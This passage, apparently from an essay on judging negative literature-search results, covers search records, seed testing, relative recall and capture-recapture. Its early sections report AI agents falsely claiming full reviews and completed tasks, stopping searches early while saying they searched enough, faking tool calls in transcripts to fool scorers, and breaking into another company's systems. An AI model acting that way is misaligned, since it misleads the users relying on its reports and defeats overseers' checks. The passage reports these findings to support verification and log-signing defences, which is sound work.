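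Courts also extend some trust to the person who describes the search. Under *SafeCard Services v. SEC* (1991), they presume that an agency's affidavit is made in good faith, and a requester can't rebut that presumption merely by speculating that other documents exist. An official who swears to a false account risks prosecution. An AI agent faces no comparable risk, so its account deserves the same presumption only if such accounts are usually accurate.

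### When the account does not match the work

The best measurement of this comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files. In one the agent plans a software team's work from its backlog, in another it vets mathematical proofs, and in each of the other three it checks a code repository for problems. The researchers hid one to four defects in each set. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Each task's files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room.

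Smyth and colleagues then compared each agent's final report with the transcript of its tool calls. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Across models, this share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

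| What happened in the run | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent left files out and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent left files out and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent left files out and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

More than half of all the claims of full coverage were false. Of the runs, 409 made the claim falsely, and at most 366 could have made it truthfully, because only 366 touched every file.

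The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were most common in the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. A false claim therefore doesn't necessarily indicate the worst work, but an admission gives the reader a warning. Runs that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, and 17.8% of those runs had read less than half of the lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool results, compared with 1.8% when some or all of the evidence had not.

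OverclaimBench tested file review, so its rates may not carry over to literature search. Its five tasks are a small sample, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Another Claude model judged what each report claimed. Literature search could be worse in one way, because there is no list of files to check the agent's account against. It could also be better, because an agent that reports "I ran six queries" makes a smaller claim than one that reports a full review.

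Other tests have found similar gaps between claimed and finished work. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 233 of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents, whose task is closer to a search. Agents often said they had searched enough whether or not they had found the best product, so the statement was a poor guide to whether they had. In the hardest version, all 50 failed runs of GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. A user who read "I compared the available options" would have had no reason to suspect this.

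### Building the record from logs

The record of a search can come from the tool logs instead of the agent's description of its own work. Smyth and colleagues could identify the false claims only because they had the transcripts. The software that runs an agent's searches can save every query, the exact response and the time, without relying on the agent's memory or summaries. The pharmacist could then see that the agent never queried the trial registry it claims to have checked.

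Checking the search log only works if the agent can't edit it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. *Assay* (2026), a system for recording evidence about software changes, offers one defence by signing each line of its log with a secret key. In a supervised set-up, the process that runs the tools holds the key and the agent never sees it. The agent could still pad the log with pointless searches, but it could not forge a signed entry for a search that never ran.

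A raw log is also hard to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) proposes a graph that links an agent's claims to its recorded actions. A separate tracing program copies the session's messages, tool calls and results into trace records. A language model then groups these into steps and phases of work and adds labelled links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from the final claim, follow the "supports" links back to a file or a command, and open the original record. In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph connected its conclusion to the tables, the plot and a script that had failed and needed repair.

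The trace records come from fixed rules, but the grouping and the links are a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that these can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and have not tested whether reviewers who use the graph catch more errors. Neither case study involved a literature search, and the method would not suit a negative claim well. A reviewer can check "The peak is at 8 p.m." by opening the table it rests on, but "No studies exist" depends on every search the agent ran and on its having missed no important search. A database that the agent never queried has no node in the graph, so a reviewer who follows the links will not come across it.

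An authentic log can also fail to support the conclusion an agent draws from it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) tested a system that binds claims to logged evidence. The system rejected all 144 attempts to tamper with the structure of the record. But it accepted all 16 claims that were written to share words with evidence that didn't support them, because it compared only the wording. A person or a better program still has to check whether the meaning of the evidence supports the claim.

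Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, made that comparison for search agents, one requirement at a time. They collected 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three conditions. After each search step, a language model recorded whether the results so far supported each condition and whether the agent treated it as satisfied. They called an answer "underverified" if at least one condition lacked support or was contradicted by the evidence when the agent gave the answer. The share of underverified answers ranged from 52.1% for Tongyi DeepResearch to 94.9% for ASearcher. In 19.1% of cases, Tongyi DeepResearch gave a correct answer without verifying every condition. Human checkers agreed with 93% of the model's judgements about which answers were underverified.

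The four kinds of failure that Ko and colleagues describe have close counterparts in a search that finds nothing. An agent may assert a condition without evidence, for example by claiming to have checked a registry it never queried. It may overlook contrary evidence, such as a relevant study in its own results. It may stagnate, repeating near-identical searches that turn up nothing new. Or it may stop before addressing part of the question, for example without considering that the relevant study might be in Japanese. These parallels are an inference, since the experiment covered questions that had an answer.

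Agents also did better when they could see such a record while they worked. With a running list of which conditions the evidence supported, an agent running gpt-oss-120b gave underverified answers in 49.8% of cases instead of 76.3%, and its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to keep searching reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised its accuracy only to 41.3%. The list barely helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose rate of underverified answers went from 52.1% to 51.4%. For a negative report, the equivalent would be a list of the sources, dates and languages within the question's scope, which the agent would have to work through before writing "none".

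### An example record

The table shows what the pharmacist might ask for, using an invented search and invented numbers. It combines the PRISMA-S items with the requirement from *Oglesby* that searchers account for places they didn't search. Patent examiners keep comparable notes of where and how they searched.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Has anyone studied drug A and drug B together in people with reduced kidney function? |
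| Scope, fixed before the search | Human studies and case reports, published or registered, in any language, up to 1 October 2026 |
| Sources and date | MEDLINE through PubMed, and the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, both on 1 October 2026 |
| Query as run | `drugA AND drugB AND ("kidney disease" OR renal OR dialysis)`, with no limits |
| Query review | A hospital librarian checked it before the run and added "renal" |
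| Records reported and received | MEDLINE: 38 and 38. ClinicalTrials.gov: 4 and 4 |
| Records read | All 42 titles and abstracts or registry entries; full text of 8, with a reason for rejecting each |
| Errors and gaps | One further article looked relevant, but the agent could not open its full text |
| In scope but not searched | Embase, conference abstracts, Japanese-language databases |
| Finding | No relevant study among the 41 records assessed; one possible study unread |

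The sources, dates, queries, counts and list of opened documents can come from the tool log, but someone has to compare the log with the question to work out the scope and which places the search left out. The reasons for rejecting the eight articles come from the agent, but the pharmacist can check those reasons by opening the articles herself.

The two counts for each source can reveal the silently shortened results that Dip and colleagues found. If MEDLINE had reported 38 matches and delivered 20, the entry would show the difference. But if a service dropped records before counting them, both numbers would be too low by the same amount and the entry would look normal.

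The record already changes what the pharmacist should believe. The agent originally said "there are no studies", but the last row makes a much narrower claim, and the obvious next step is to get the unread article. She could also search the sources listed as unsearched, especially if she knows that much of the research on one of the drugs was published in Japanese.

The record still doesn't give her the detection probability. A bad record can show that this probability is close to zero, for example because the search used a filter that nothing could match, but a clean one shows only that the search avoided the faults its readers thought to look for. If the query left out an older name for drug B, no entry would mention it. Two sensible colleagues could read the whole record and put the chance that the search would find an existing study at 90% and 50%. If the pharmacist starts with a 30%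 chance that a study exists, a negative report lowers it to about 4% under the first estimate and about 18% under the second. She could start to settle the disagreement by checking whether the query finds a study of the two drugs that she already knows about.

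## The view that a search must first find items already known

On this view, nobody should rely on a search to show whether unknown relevant items exist until it has found the ones already known. A pharmacist can test a search by checking whether it retrieves a known relevant item. If it misses an item it should have matched, it can miss others too, however good its record looks.

A test like this could have exposed the missing synonym in the kidney query, which a second librarian might have overlooked. Suppose the pharmacist knew of a study called "Drug A in adults with renal impairment". She could have removed drug B from the query and checked whether the rest retrieved that study. The search would have missed it, and she would have found the missing synonym in the study's title. Searchers call known items used in this way seeds.

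### A control that uses the same filters

The simplest test uses a single seed, called a positive control. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* illustrates it with four invented chat messages:

| ID | Channel | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| M01 | CH01 | 2 January 2026 | alpha |
| M02 | CH02 | 2 January 2026 | alpha |
| M03 | CH01 | 3 January 2026 | beta |
| M04 | CH01 | 4 January 2026 | alpha |

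A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January correctly returns nothing, because the only message in that channel that day, M03, says "beta". But a search with a broken date filter would also return nothing. To rule this out, the searcher looks for "beta" with the same filters. This search should return M03. If it does, the filters work for these values and the empty result for "alpha" is credible.

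A control without the filters would be no use here, because a plain search for "alpha" would return M01, M02 and M04 even if the date filter were broken. The agent that searched a chat workspace made this mistake by leaving the malformed filter out of its control query. The control should also use the same filter values as the search. In the people-search service that Li and colleagues tested, a control with the job level "vp" would have passed, even though "vice_president" silently returned nothing.

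The example's author fixed the expected answers before writing the search program, then put eight faults into copies of the code to check that the tests caught them. Even so, a passing control is weak evidence that the search will find items worded differently. A search for "beta" finds M03, but a search for "alpha" would miss a message that said "the first Greek letter". Testing for such misses requires many seeds with varied wording.

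### Planted faults in software

Software testers have a similar problem, because a test that finds no faults may mean that the program is sound or that the test is weak. Around 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg described a remedy, error seeding, in which someone adds faults to a program without telling the testers and counts how many of them the testers find. The idea came from air-defence radar, where the system showed operators simulated aircraft to keep them alert and to measure how many they noticed.

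If testers find *s* of *S* planted faults and *n* real ones, they can estimate the total number of real faults as *n* × *S*/*s*. For example, if they find 80 of 100 planted faults and 240 real ones, the program probably had about 300 real faults, of which about 60 have not been found. This estimate is not useful for a negative report, because when *n* is zero the formula gives zero whether the testers caught 99 of the planted faults or only two. The share of planted faults found, *s*/*S*, is useful in that case because it estimates the chance of finding a real one.

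That works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, states this assumption explicitly. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" but still argues that an estimate with known weaknesses is better than a guess. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test on 408 faulty versions of 17 Pascal programs, each made by planting a single error. The planted errors varied widely in difficulty, and so did the programs' own errors. Andrews and colleagues found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, whereas faults made by small automatic changes to the code were similar to real ones. Planted items can therefore make a search look either better or worse than it is.

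### Relative recall

People who test literature searches use real studies that they already know about, because they can't plant a study in MEDLINE. The share of these studies that a search finds is its relative recall. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to measure it. The law firm can adapt this method to its question. It knows of no decision that refuses to enforce the clause, but it knows of decisions that enforce it. A search for every decision about the clause should retrieve the decisions it knows of, and the agent can then read all the results to look for refusals.

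1. Before anyone writes a query, the firm collects known decisions from several places, such as a treatise, an old memo and the citations in recent briefs. It should avoid using the database that the agent will search. Suppose it collects 24.
2. It withholds the list from the agent.
3. It looks up each decision in the database by its citation. Four are missing, so it sets them aside, because no query could retrieve them.
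4. The agent runs its search in the usual way.
5. The firm counts how many of the remaining 20 decisions the search retrieved. If it retrieved 19, relative recall is 95%.
6. Someone reads the missed decision to find out why the search missed it.

In a database of journal articles, a reviewer can count how many seeds a search found by first writing a query that joins the identifiers of all the seeds with OR. Running that query AND the search under test returns the seeds the search found, and running that query NOT the search returns the ones it missed.

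The search found 19 of the 20 seeds in the database (95%), but only 79% of all 24 seeds, because the other four decisions weren't in the database. The firm would have to search elsewhere to find decisions like those four. A better query can't always solve this problem. *Search strategy development* describes a review of prognostic factors in which a broader database search would still have missed some known studies, and the reviewers needed other search methods to find them.

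Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, measured relative recall on a larger scale. They tested three versions of a widely used MEDLINE filter for randomised trials. Their seeds were the 2,014 trials included in 105 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough systematic reviews. MEDLINE contained 1,456 of these trials. The broadest version of the filter retrieved 1,422 of those (98%), and the narrowest retrieved 91%. If the trials missing from MEDLINE are counted too, the broadest version's recall falls to about 70%.

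The 98% is probably a little high. Sampson and colleagues chose only reviews that had used the filter, so a trial that the filter missed could be a seed only if the reviewers had found it another way. The typical review searched five databases and used two other methods, which limits the problem. But if every search behind the seeds missed the same kind of trial, testing against the seeds would not reveal the gap. Sampson and colleagues warn that relative recall can be high even when true recall is close to zero.

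Reviewers rarely report this kind of test. Lagisz and colleagues surveyed 100 systematic reviews from many disciplines and 100 protocols for Cochrane reviews, all from 2022. Only one document in each group mentioned checking the search against known studies. Some reviewers may have checked without reporting it.

### How much a perfect score proves

A search that finds all 10 of 10 seeds may still have recall below 100%. For this reason, *Systematic review identifies six metrics and one method for assessing literature search* (2018), a review of 50 studies of search effectiveness, recommends that researchers report confidence intervals. The interval is simple to calculate when the search finds every seed.

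Let *R* be the search's true recall, and suppose that each seed is an independent random draw from all the relevant items. The chance of finding one seed is *R*, so the chance of finding all *k* of them is *R*ᵏ. A 95% lower bound is the value of *R* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

*R*ᵏ = 0.05, so *R* = 0.05^(1/*k*)

For 10 seeds this gives about 74%. A search with a true recall below 74% would find all 10 seeds less than 5% of the time. If the search misses one seed, the calculation uses the chance of at most one miss. For 20 seeds:

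*R*²⁰ + 20*R*¹⁹(1 − *R*) = 0.05

The lower bound is about 78%, compared with 86% when the search finds all 20 seeds. The next table gives the bound for other numbers of seeds. Its last column applies the bound to the pharmacist, who starts with a 30% chance that a study exists. It assumes that there is at most one such study and that the search's detection probability equals the lower bound.

| Seeds | Lower bound, all found | Lower bound, one missed | Chance that a study exists after a negative report, all seeds found |
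|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 10% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% | 6% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% | 2% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% | 1% |

The table shows that the view is too strict if it rejects every search that misses a known item. A search that misses one seed in 59 has a better lower bound than one that finds 20 out of 20. The reason for the miss also matters. If the search missed a seed because the query lacks a common synonym, it will probably miss other studies too, and the searcher should add the synonym.

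Once the searcher has revised the query to find a missed seed, that seed can no longer test it. Lagisz and colleagues suggest reading the missed studies, adding their terms to the query and measuring relative recall again. This improves the query, but a searcher who repeats it often enough will reach 100% on those seeds whatever the query's true recall. Lecture slides by Scells (2023) show one way to avoid this by splitting the seeds into a set for developing the query, a set for validating it and an unseen set for testing it. The bound in the table applies only to the unseen set.

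The assumption that seeds are independent is often wrong too. If 20 seed studies come from one research group that always writes "renal impairment", a query that matches one will probably match them all, so the test is closer to having one seed than 20.

### Seeds drawn at random

A method from electronic discovery draws the seeds at random. In discovery, parties to a lawsuit must find and hand over the relevant documents in their files, and can easily overestimate how well they have searched. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers and paralegals thought they had found 75% of the relevant documents when they had found 20%. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, cite this result and propose a "target method" for deciding when a search can stop.

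A reviewer first reads documents drawn at random from the collection until they have found ten relevant ones, which become the target. A separate search that uses no information about the target then retrieves documents from the whole collection and stops only when it has retrieved all ten. Cormack and Grossman prove that such a search finds at least 70% of the relevant documents at least 95% of the time.

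This is because the search can stop before reaching 70% recall only if all ten targets are in the first 70% of the relevant documents, taken in the order the search retrieves them. Each target has a 70% chance of being there, so the chance for all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. (Cormack and Grossman's proof uses an approximation that gives just under 5%.) The guarantee does not depend on how the search ranks documents. It also accounts for documents that are hard to find, because drawing the targets at random includes them in proportion to how common they are.

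The rarer the relevant documents are, the more the reviewer must read. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the reviewer must read about 1,000 random documents to find ten relevant ones. If 100 documents in 500,000 are relevant, the reviewer must read about 50,000. Cormack and Grossman simulated the method on 555 topics from eight test collections. In one collection of 528,256 documents, where each topic had between 4 and 161 relevant documents, the method required reading an average of 169,907 documents per topic. It reached 70% recall on 89% of the topics in that collection, below the rate it guarantees, and on at least 96% in each of the other seven.

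Cormack and Grossman also tested a less laborious "knee method", which stops when relevant documents have become much rarer than they were earlier. It needed only 7,575 documents per topic in the same collection and reached 70% recall on all or nearly all of the topics. But it works by comparing early finds with later ones, so it gives no stopping point for a search that has found nothing.

The target method has a similar problem with a negative report. If a collection contains no relevant documents, the reviewer will read all of it without finding ten, and will know the answer without running the search. The method is more practical when the item sought belongs to a larger class. If 1% of the decisions in a database concern arbitration clauses like the client's, the law firm could read about 1,000 random decisions to get ten seeds, then use them to measure how well the search finds decisions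 about such clauses in general. The search could still miss a decision that refuses to enforce such a clause, because that decision might use different language.

### How missed studies differ from found ones

Most seeds are known because someone has already found them, so they are not a random sample. Whatever made them easy to find then may make them easy to find again. Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2022), in *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies*, provide a way to estimate how much this matters. They checked which of the 2,080 references to included studies in 60 Cochrane reviews had been found by the reviews' own database searches. Of these references, 1,989 were in at least one of three large databases (MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL). The searches of those databases found 1,724 of the 1,989 and missed the other 265.

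Of the missed references, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of those the searches found. Most databases let users search only the title, abstract, author keywords and subject headings, so a query has fewer words to match when a study has no abstract. The missed references were also older, with 28% published before 1991, compared with 17% of those found.

These percentages imply rough recall figures of 89% for references with an abstract and 70% for those without one, and of 80% for references from before 1991 and 88% for later ones. Suppose all the pharmacist's seeds have abstracts and give her a relative recall of 89%. If the study she is worried about also has an abstract, a negative report lowers the chance that it exists from 30% to about 4.5%. If it has no abstract, the chance falls only to about 11%.

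Results also varied by topic. Searches of the three databases found 92% of the references about drugs but 74% of those about other treatments. Ewald and colleagues suggest that drugs are easier to search for because they have generic names, trade names and codes, while people describe something like a psychological treatment in many different ways. That helps the pharmacist, but the inventor's hinge is probably more like the psychological treatment, so a high score on seeds with standard names would give him little reassurance.

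The differences in age and abstracts may partly reflect a few large reviews. After removing duplicates, Ewald and colleagues found that 62% of the missed references that were in the databases concerned nutrition or physical activity and 74% concerned cardiovascular disease. Only two were not in English, so the study provides almost no evidence of how well a search would find Japanese papers. Like a benchmark's answer key, the sample also leaves out any study that nobody has found.

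### Seeds that an AI agent can find too easily

An AI agent can sometimes find a seed without a good search. If the seed is a famous trial, the agent may search for a title it learned in training, much as Claude Opus 5.5 often answered from memory in Chandradevan and colleagues' test. It has no such title for an unknown study, so finding a seed this way doesn't show how likely the agent is to find unknown studies. To check for this, the tester can rerun only the queries in the search log that describe the topic, leave out any that contain a seed's title or author, and count the seeds that still turn up.

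An agent can also collect the whole reference list of an earlier review, which is a sensible way to search. But if the tester took the seeds from the same review, the agent will get a perfect score without showing that it can find a study no review lists.

Users often put seed studies in the agent's instructions, so those studies can no longer be used to test its search. The pharmacist might naturally paste in three studies and ask for more like them, and this may well improve the search. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports that models write better queries from guided prompts when the prompts include well-chosen seed studies. But she then needs other studies to test the agent with, because it has already seen those three.

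Tests of queries written by language models show why each search needs its own check. Researchers commonly score such a query by the share of a published review's studies that it retrieves, a form of relative recall. According to *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on ChatGPT in 2023. Staudinger and colleagues got significantly lower recall when they tried to reproduce it in 2024 with newer versions of ChatGPT and some open models. Nasser, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, say that automated methods still often have poor recall without extensive help from experts. Tay, in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*, judges that as of 2026 queries written by language models are not reliable enough to replace expert searchers. An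 agent that runs many searches and reads the results may do better than a single query, but a good score for one model or prompt is weak evidence that another will perform well.

Planted items avoid the problem of memory, since no model can have seen them in training. A tester can plant items only in a collection they control, such as a company's emails or the sets of files in which the OverclaimBench researchers hid defects. Planted items may also be too easy to find. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether any employee leaked a design and plants ten fake emails with the subject "confidential hinge design". Almost any search would find them, while an email that really leaked the design might refer to it only as "the thing we discussed". *Fault-Based Testing* gives a rule that would help here, which is to discard any planted fault that almost every test catches.

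The tester should therefore withhold the seeds from the AI agent and choose ones it is unlikely to find by a shortcut. Recent studies are useful because they may be newer than both the model's training data and the latest review, though they must be old enough to have entered the database. Obscure studies, such as old papers with no abstract and few citations, more closely resemble those that searches miss. The set should also include studies that use other words for the same thing, such as a trade name or an outdated term. The tester can look for these by following citations or asking specialists, since a keyword search tends to return studies that use the familiar words.

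It helps to report results for the easy and hard seeds separately. Suppose the agent finds all 12 recent studies with abstracts but only 5 of 8 older ones without. Its overall relative recall is 85%, but for the older studies it is 63%, and with only eight seeds the 95% lower bound is 29%. If the pharmacist suspects that the missing study is an old one with no abstract, the result for the older studies is more relevant to her than the overall figure.

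## The view that overlap between searches shows how much is missing

Seeds test a search against items that someone already knows, but a second search can supply the test items instead. On this view, the more the results of two independent searches overlap, the fewer studies remain to be found. Ecologists turned this reasoning into a calculation called capture-recapture, and some systematic reviewers use it to estimate how many studies they have missed.

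### From fish to studies

To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later takes a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. *Use of capture-recapture techniques to estimate population size and population totals* notes that statisticians have also used it to adjust the US census.

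For a literature search, let *N* be the unknown number of relevant studies. One search finds *n*₁ of them, another finds *n*₂, and *m* studies are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the second should find the same share of the first search's studies as it finds of all studies:

*m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*, so *N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

Suppose an agent and a hospital librarian separately look for studies of drug A in people with kidney disease. The agent finds 30, the librarian finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 24/18 = 40 studies. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four are missing.

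Each list also provides known studies for testing the other search. The agent found 18 of the librarian's 24 studies (75%), and the librarian found 18 of the agent's 30 (60%). If the searches are independent, the chance that both miss a given study is 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%, so both would miss about four of the estimated 40 studies.

The basic formula is biased when the numbers are small, so researchers often use Chapman's correction:

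*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

For the drug A studies, this gives 39.8, almost the same as before. For lists of three and four studies with one in common, it gives 9 instead of 12. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* calculates that widely used estimates from 1951, the year Chapman published his, are often too small.

The estimate also has a margin of error. Its variance is approximately

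(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*)/((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))

which here is 7.7, so the 95% interval runs from about 34 to 45 studies. Since the two searchers have already found 36, between zero and nine are missing.

The pharmacist wants to know about drugs A and B together, but neither search found a study of the combination. The calculation requires some found studies, so she used the broader set of studies of drug A. If a study of both drugs would be about as easy to find as the others in that set, the two searches together had a 90% chance of finding it. A negative report then lowers the chance that one exists from 30% to about 4%.

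### Three or more searches

With several searches, an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987 uses only the number of items found exactly once, *f*₁, and exactly twice, *f*₂. It estimates the number never found as

*f*₀ = *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

If most items have turned up only once, the searches are still finding new material and have probably missed a lot, whereas little remains if most have turned up twice. The formula comes from a model in which the number of times the searches find an item follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The chances of zero, one and two finds are then e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Squaring the chance of one find and dividing by twice the chance of two gives exactly the chance of zero. When some items are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the number missed.

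*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant. Five programs picked documents for a reviewer to read. After 500 decisions, they had found 92 relevant documents: 40 by one program only, 33 by two and 19 by three or four. Chao's formula gives 40²/(2 × 33), or about 24 missing, for an estimated total of 116, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145.

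Log-linear models use the full pattern of overlap. Fewster (2015) describes how ecologists write each animal's capture history as a row of ones and zeros, one per attempt to catch it. An animal that was never caught has a row of zeros and doesn't appear in the data. A log-linear model expresses the logarithm of the number of items with each history as a sum of terms. There is one term per source, plus optional terms for pairs of sources that tend to contain the same items. The model then predicts how many items have the all-zero history.

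A review of how long hepatitis B vaccination protects people shows how this works. Poorolajal, Haghdoost and colleagues (2010), in *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias*, found 34 eligible studies. Databases supplied 21 of them, reference lists 26, and conferences and personal contacts 6. These totals and the paper's estimates together imply the following counts:

| Where the reviewers found the study | Studies |
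|---|---|
| Databases only | 7 |
| Reference lists only | 9 |
| Contacts only | 1 |
| Databases and reference lists | 12 |
| Reference lists and contacts | 3 |
| Databases and contacts | 0 |
| All three | 2 |
| None | ? |

Poorolajal and colleagues fitted eight models. The simplest, which treats the three sources as independent, gave a total of 39 studies, so they estimated that the search was 87.2% complete. They chose it because it scored best on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity. Five other models gave totals between 37 and 41, and two gave an infinite total.

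The infinite estimates come from a single empty cell. One of these models assumes that databases and contacts are independent among studies missing from the reference lists, so it estimates the number of studies that no source found as 7 × 1/0. If one study had come from both databases and contacts but no reference list, the estimate would have been 7. The paper's 95% interval of 4.2 to 6.2 missing studies does not account for the choice of model, even though the usual statistical test rejected none of the eight.

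The choice of model matters in larger reviews too. *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (Rücker, Reiser and colleagues, 2011) compared models chosen by hand with models selected by a program. For a gastroenterology review, the estimated number of missing articles was 82 with the hand-chosen model and 127 with the program-selected one. For a haematology review, the estimates were 140 and 188.

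### Estimates for published reviews

The earliest of these studies had nearly ideal conditions. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) looked for randomised trials published in one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, from January 1984 to October 1994. They searched MEDLINE and independently searched the journal by hand. Airey, Spoor and colleagues report in *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches* that both methods found 115 trials, MEDLINE alone found 35, and the hand search alone found 8. The estimated total was 160, two more than the 158 found.

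Spoor and colleagues attribute the hand search's misses to human error, and MEDLINE's to poor indexing or abstracts that did not describe the study design. These different causes make it plausible that the misses were independent, though both searches could have missed a trial whose authors described its design poorly.

Two papers tested the method as a rule for when to stop searching, using a finished review of decision-support tools for osteoporosis. *Estimating the Horizon of articles to decide when to stop searching* (Kastner, Straus and Goldsmith, 2007) took the four databases in the order MEDLINE, EMBASE, CINAHL and EBM Reviews, and estimated that the review had captured 68% of the potentially relevant articles and missed 592. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) added an estimate for the articles that passed full-text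 screening. The review had 42 of an estimated 49, which is 86%, although the abstract gives 81%.

Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, applied the method to a review of ways to measure the quality of trauma care. The review included 40 articles, and they estimated that it had missed three. They suggest that reviewers might stop searching once they have found, say, 80% of the estimated total.

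| Review and stage | Found | Estimated total | Estimated missing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor: trials in one journal | 158 | 160 | 2 (0 to 6) |
| Kastner: titles and abstracts | 1,246 | 1,838 | 592 |
| Kastner: full text | 42 | 49 | 7 |
| Stelfox: articles selected for full-text review | 186 | 236 | 50 (25 to 98) |
| Stelfox: articles included | 40 | 43 | 3 (0 to 6) |
| Poorolajal: studies included | 34 | 39 | 5 (4 to 6) |

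Under an 80% rule, the trauma search would fail at the full-text stage, where it reached 79%, but pass among the included articles, where it reached 93%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which items the reviewers count, probably because early lists contain many loosely related articles that differ from one database to another.

The trauma review also shows how a new source can overturn an estimate. After MEDLINE and Embase, Stelfox and colleagues had 174 articles for full-text review and an estimated total of 186, so the search seemed 94% complete, with 12 articles missing. CINAHL, a database of nursing and allied health journals, then supplied exactly 12 more. But the new overlap raised the estimated total to 236, far outside the earlier 95% interval of 180 to 194.

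*Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles* (Lane, Dykeman and Ferri) also applied the method, to studies of patient rounds in critical care, and *Bibliographic search with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) proposed its own stopping rule. But an estimate for a real review is hard to check, because nobody knows how many studies the review missed.

### A simulation with known answers

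Bron and colleagues avoided this problem by running simulations on 94 sets of documents from finished reviews, in which reviewers had already marked every document as relevant or not. Four machine-learning programs and one that picked at random took turns proposing the next document, and the simulation looked up the reviewers' decision. Every ten decisions, it calculated how many relevant documents remained and whether the review could stop. Bron and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times on each set, starting from different documents.

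With a target of 95% recall, stopping on Chao's estimate alone gave an average recall of 84%, and only 10% of runs reached the target, because the estimates tended to be too low. A more cautious rule, which used the upper end of the 95% interval, raised average recall to 95.9%, and 70% of runs reached the target after reading an average of 40% of the documents.

Even the cautious rule failed in 30% of runs, probably partly because it checked the estimate every ten documents and stopped the first time the number looked good enough, which gave it many chances to stop on a low estimate. A single estimated total also doesn't show how confident reviewers can be of having reached a given recall, which *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues they should be able to describe if they stop early.

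Other stopping rules were about as reliable or more so. AutoStop reached the 95% target in 89% of runs but read 74% of the documents. Cormack and Grossman's "budget method" reached it in 76% of runs after reading only 35%, without estimating how many documents were missing. It combines a rule about how fast relevant documents become rarer with a limit on total reading.

The results for a 100% target are the most relevant to a negative report. When the cautious version of Chao's method indicated 100% recall after rounding, average recall was 98%, but only 53% of runs had found every relevant document. The test was also easier than the pharmacist's problem, because each set contained at least ten relevant documents and every run began with five of them.

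### When both searches miss the same items

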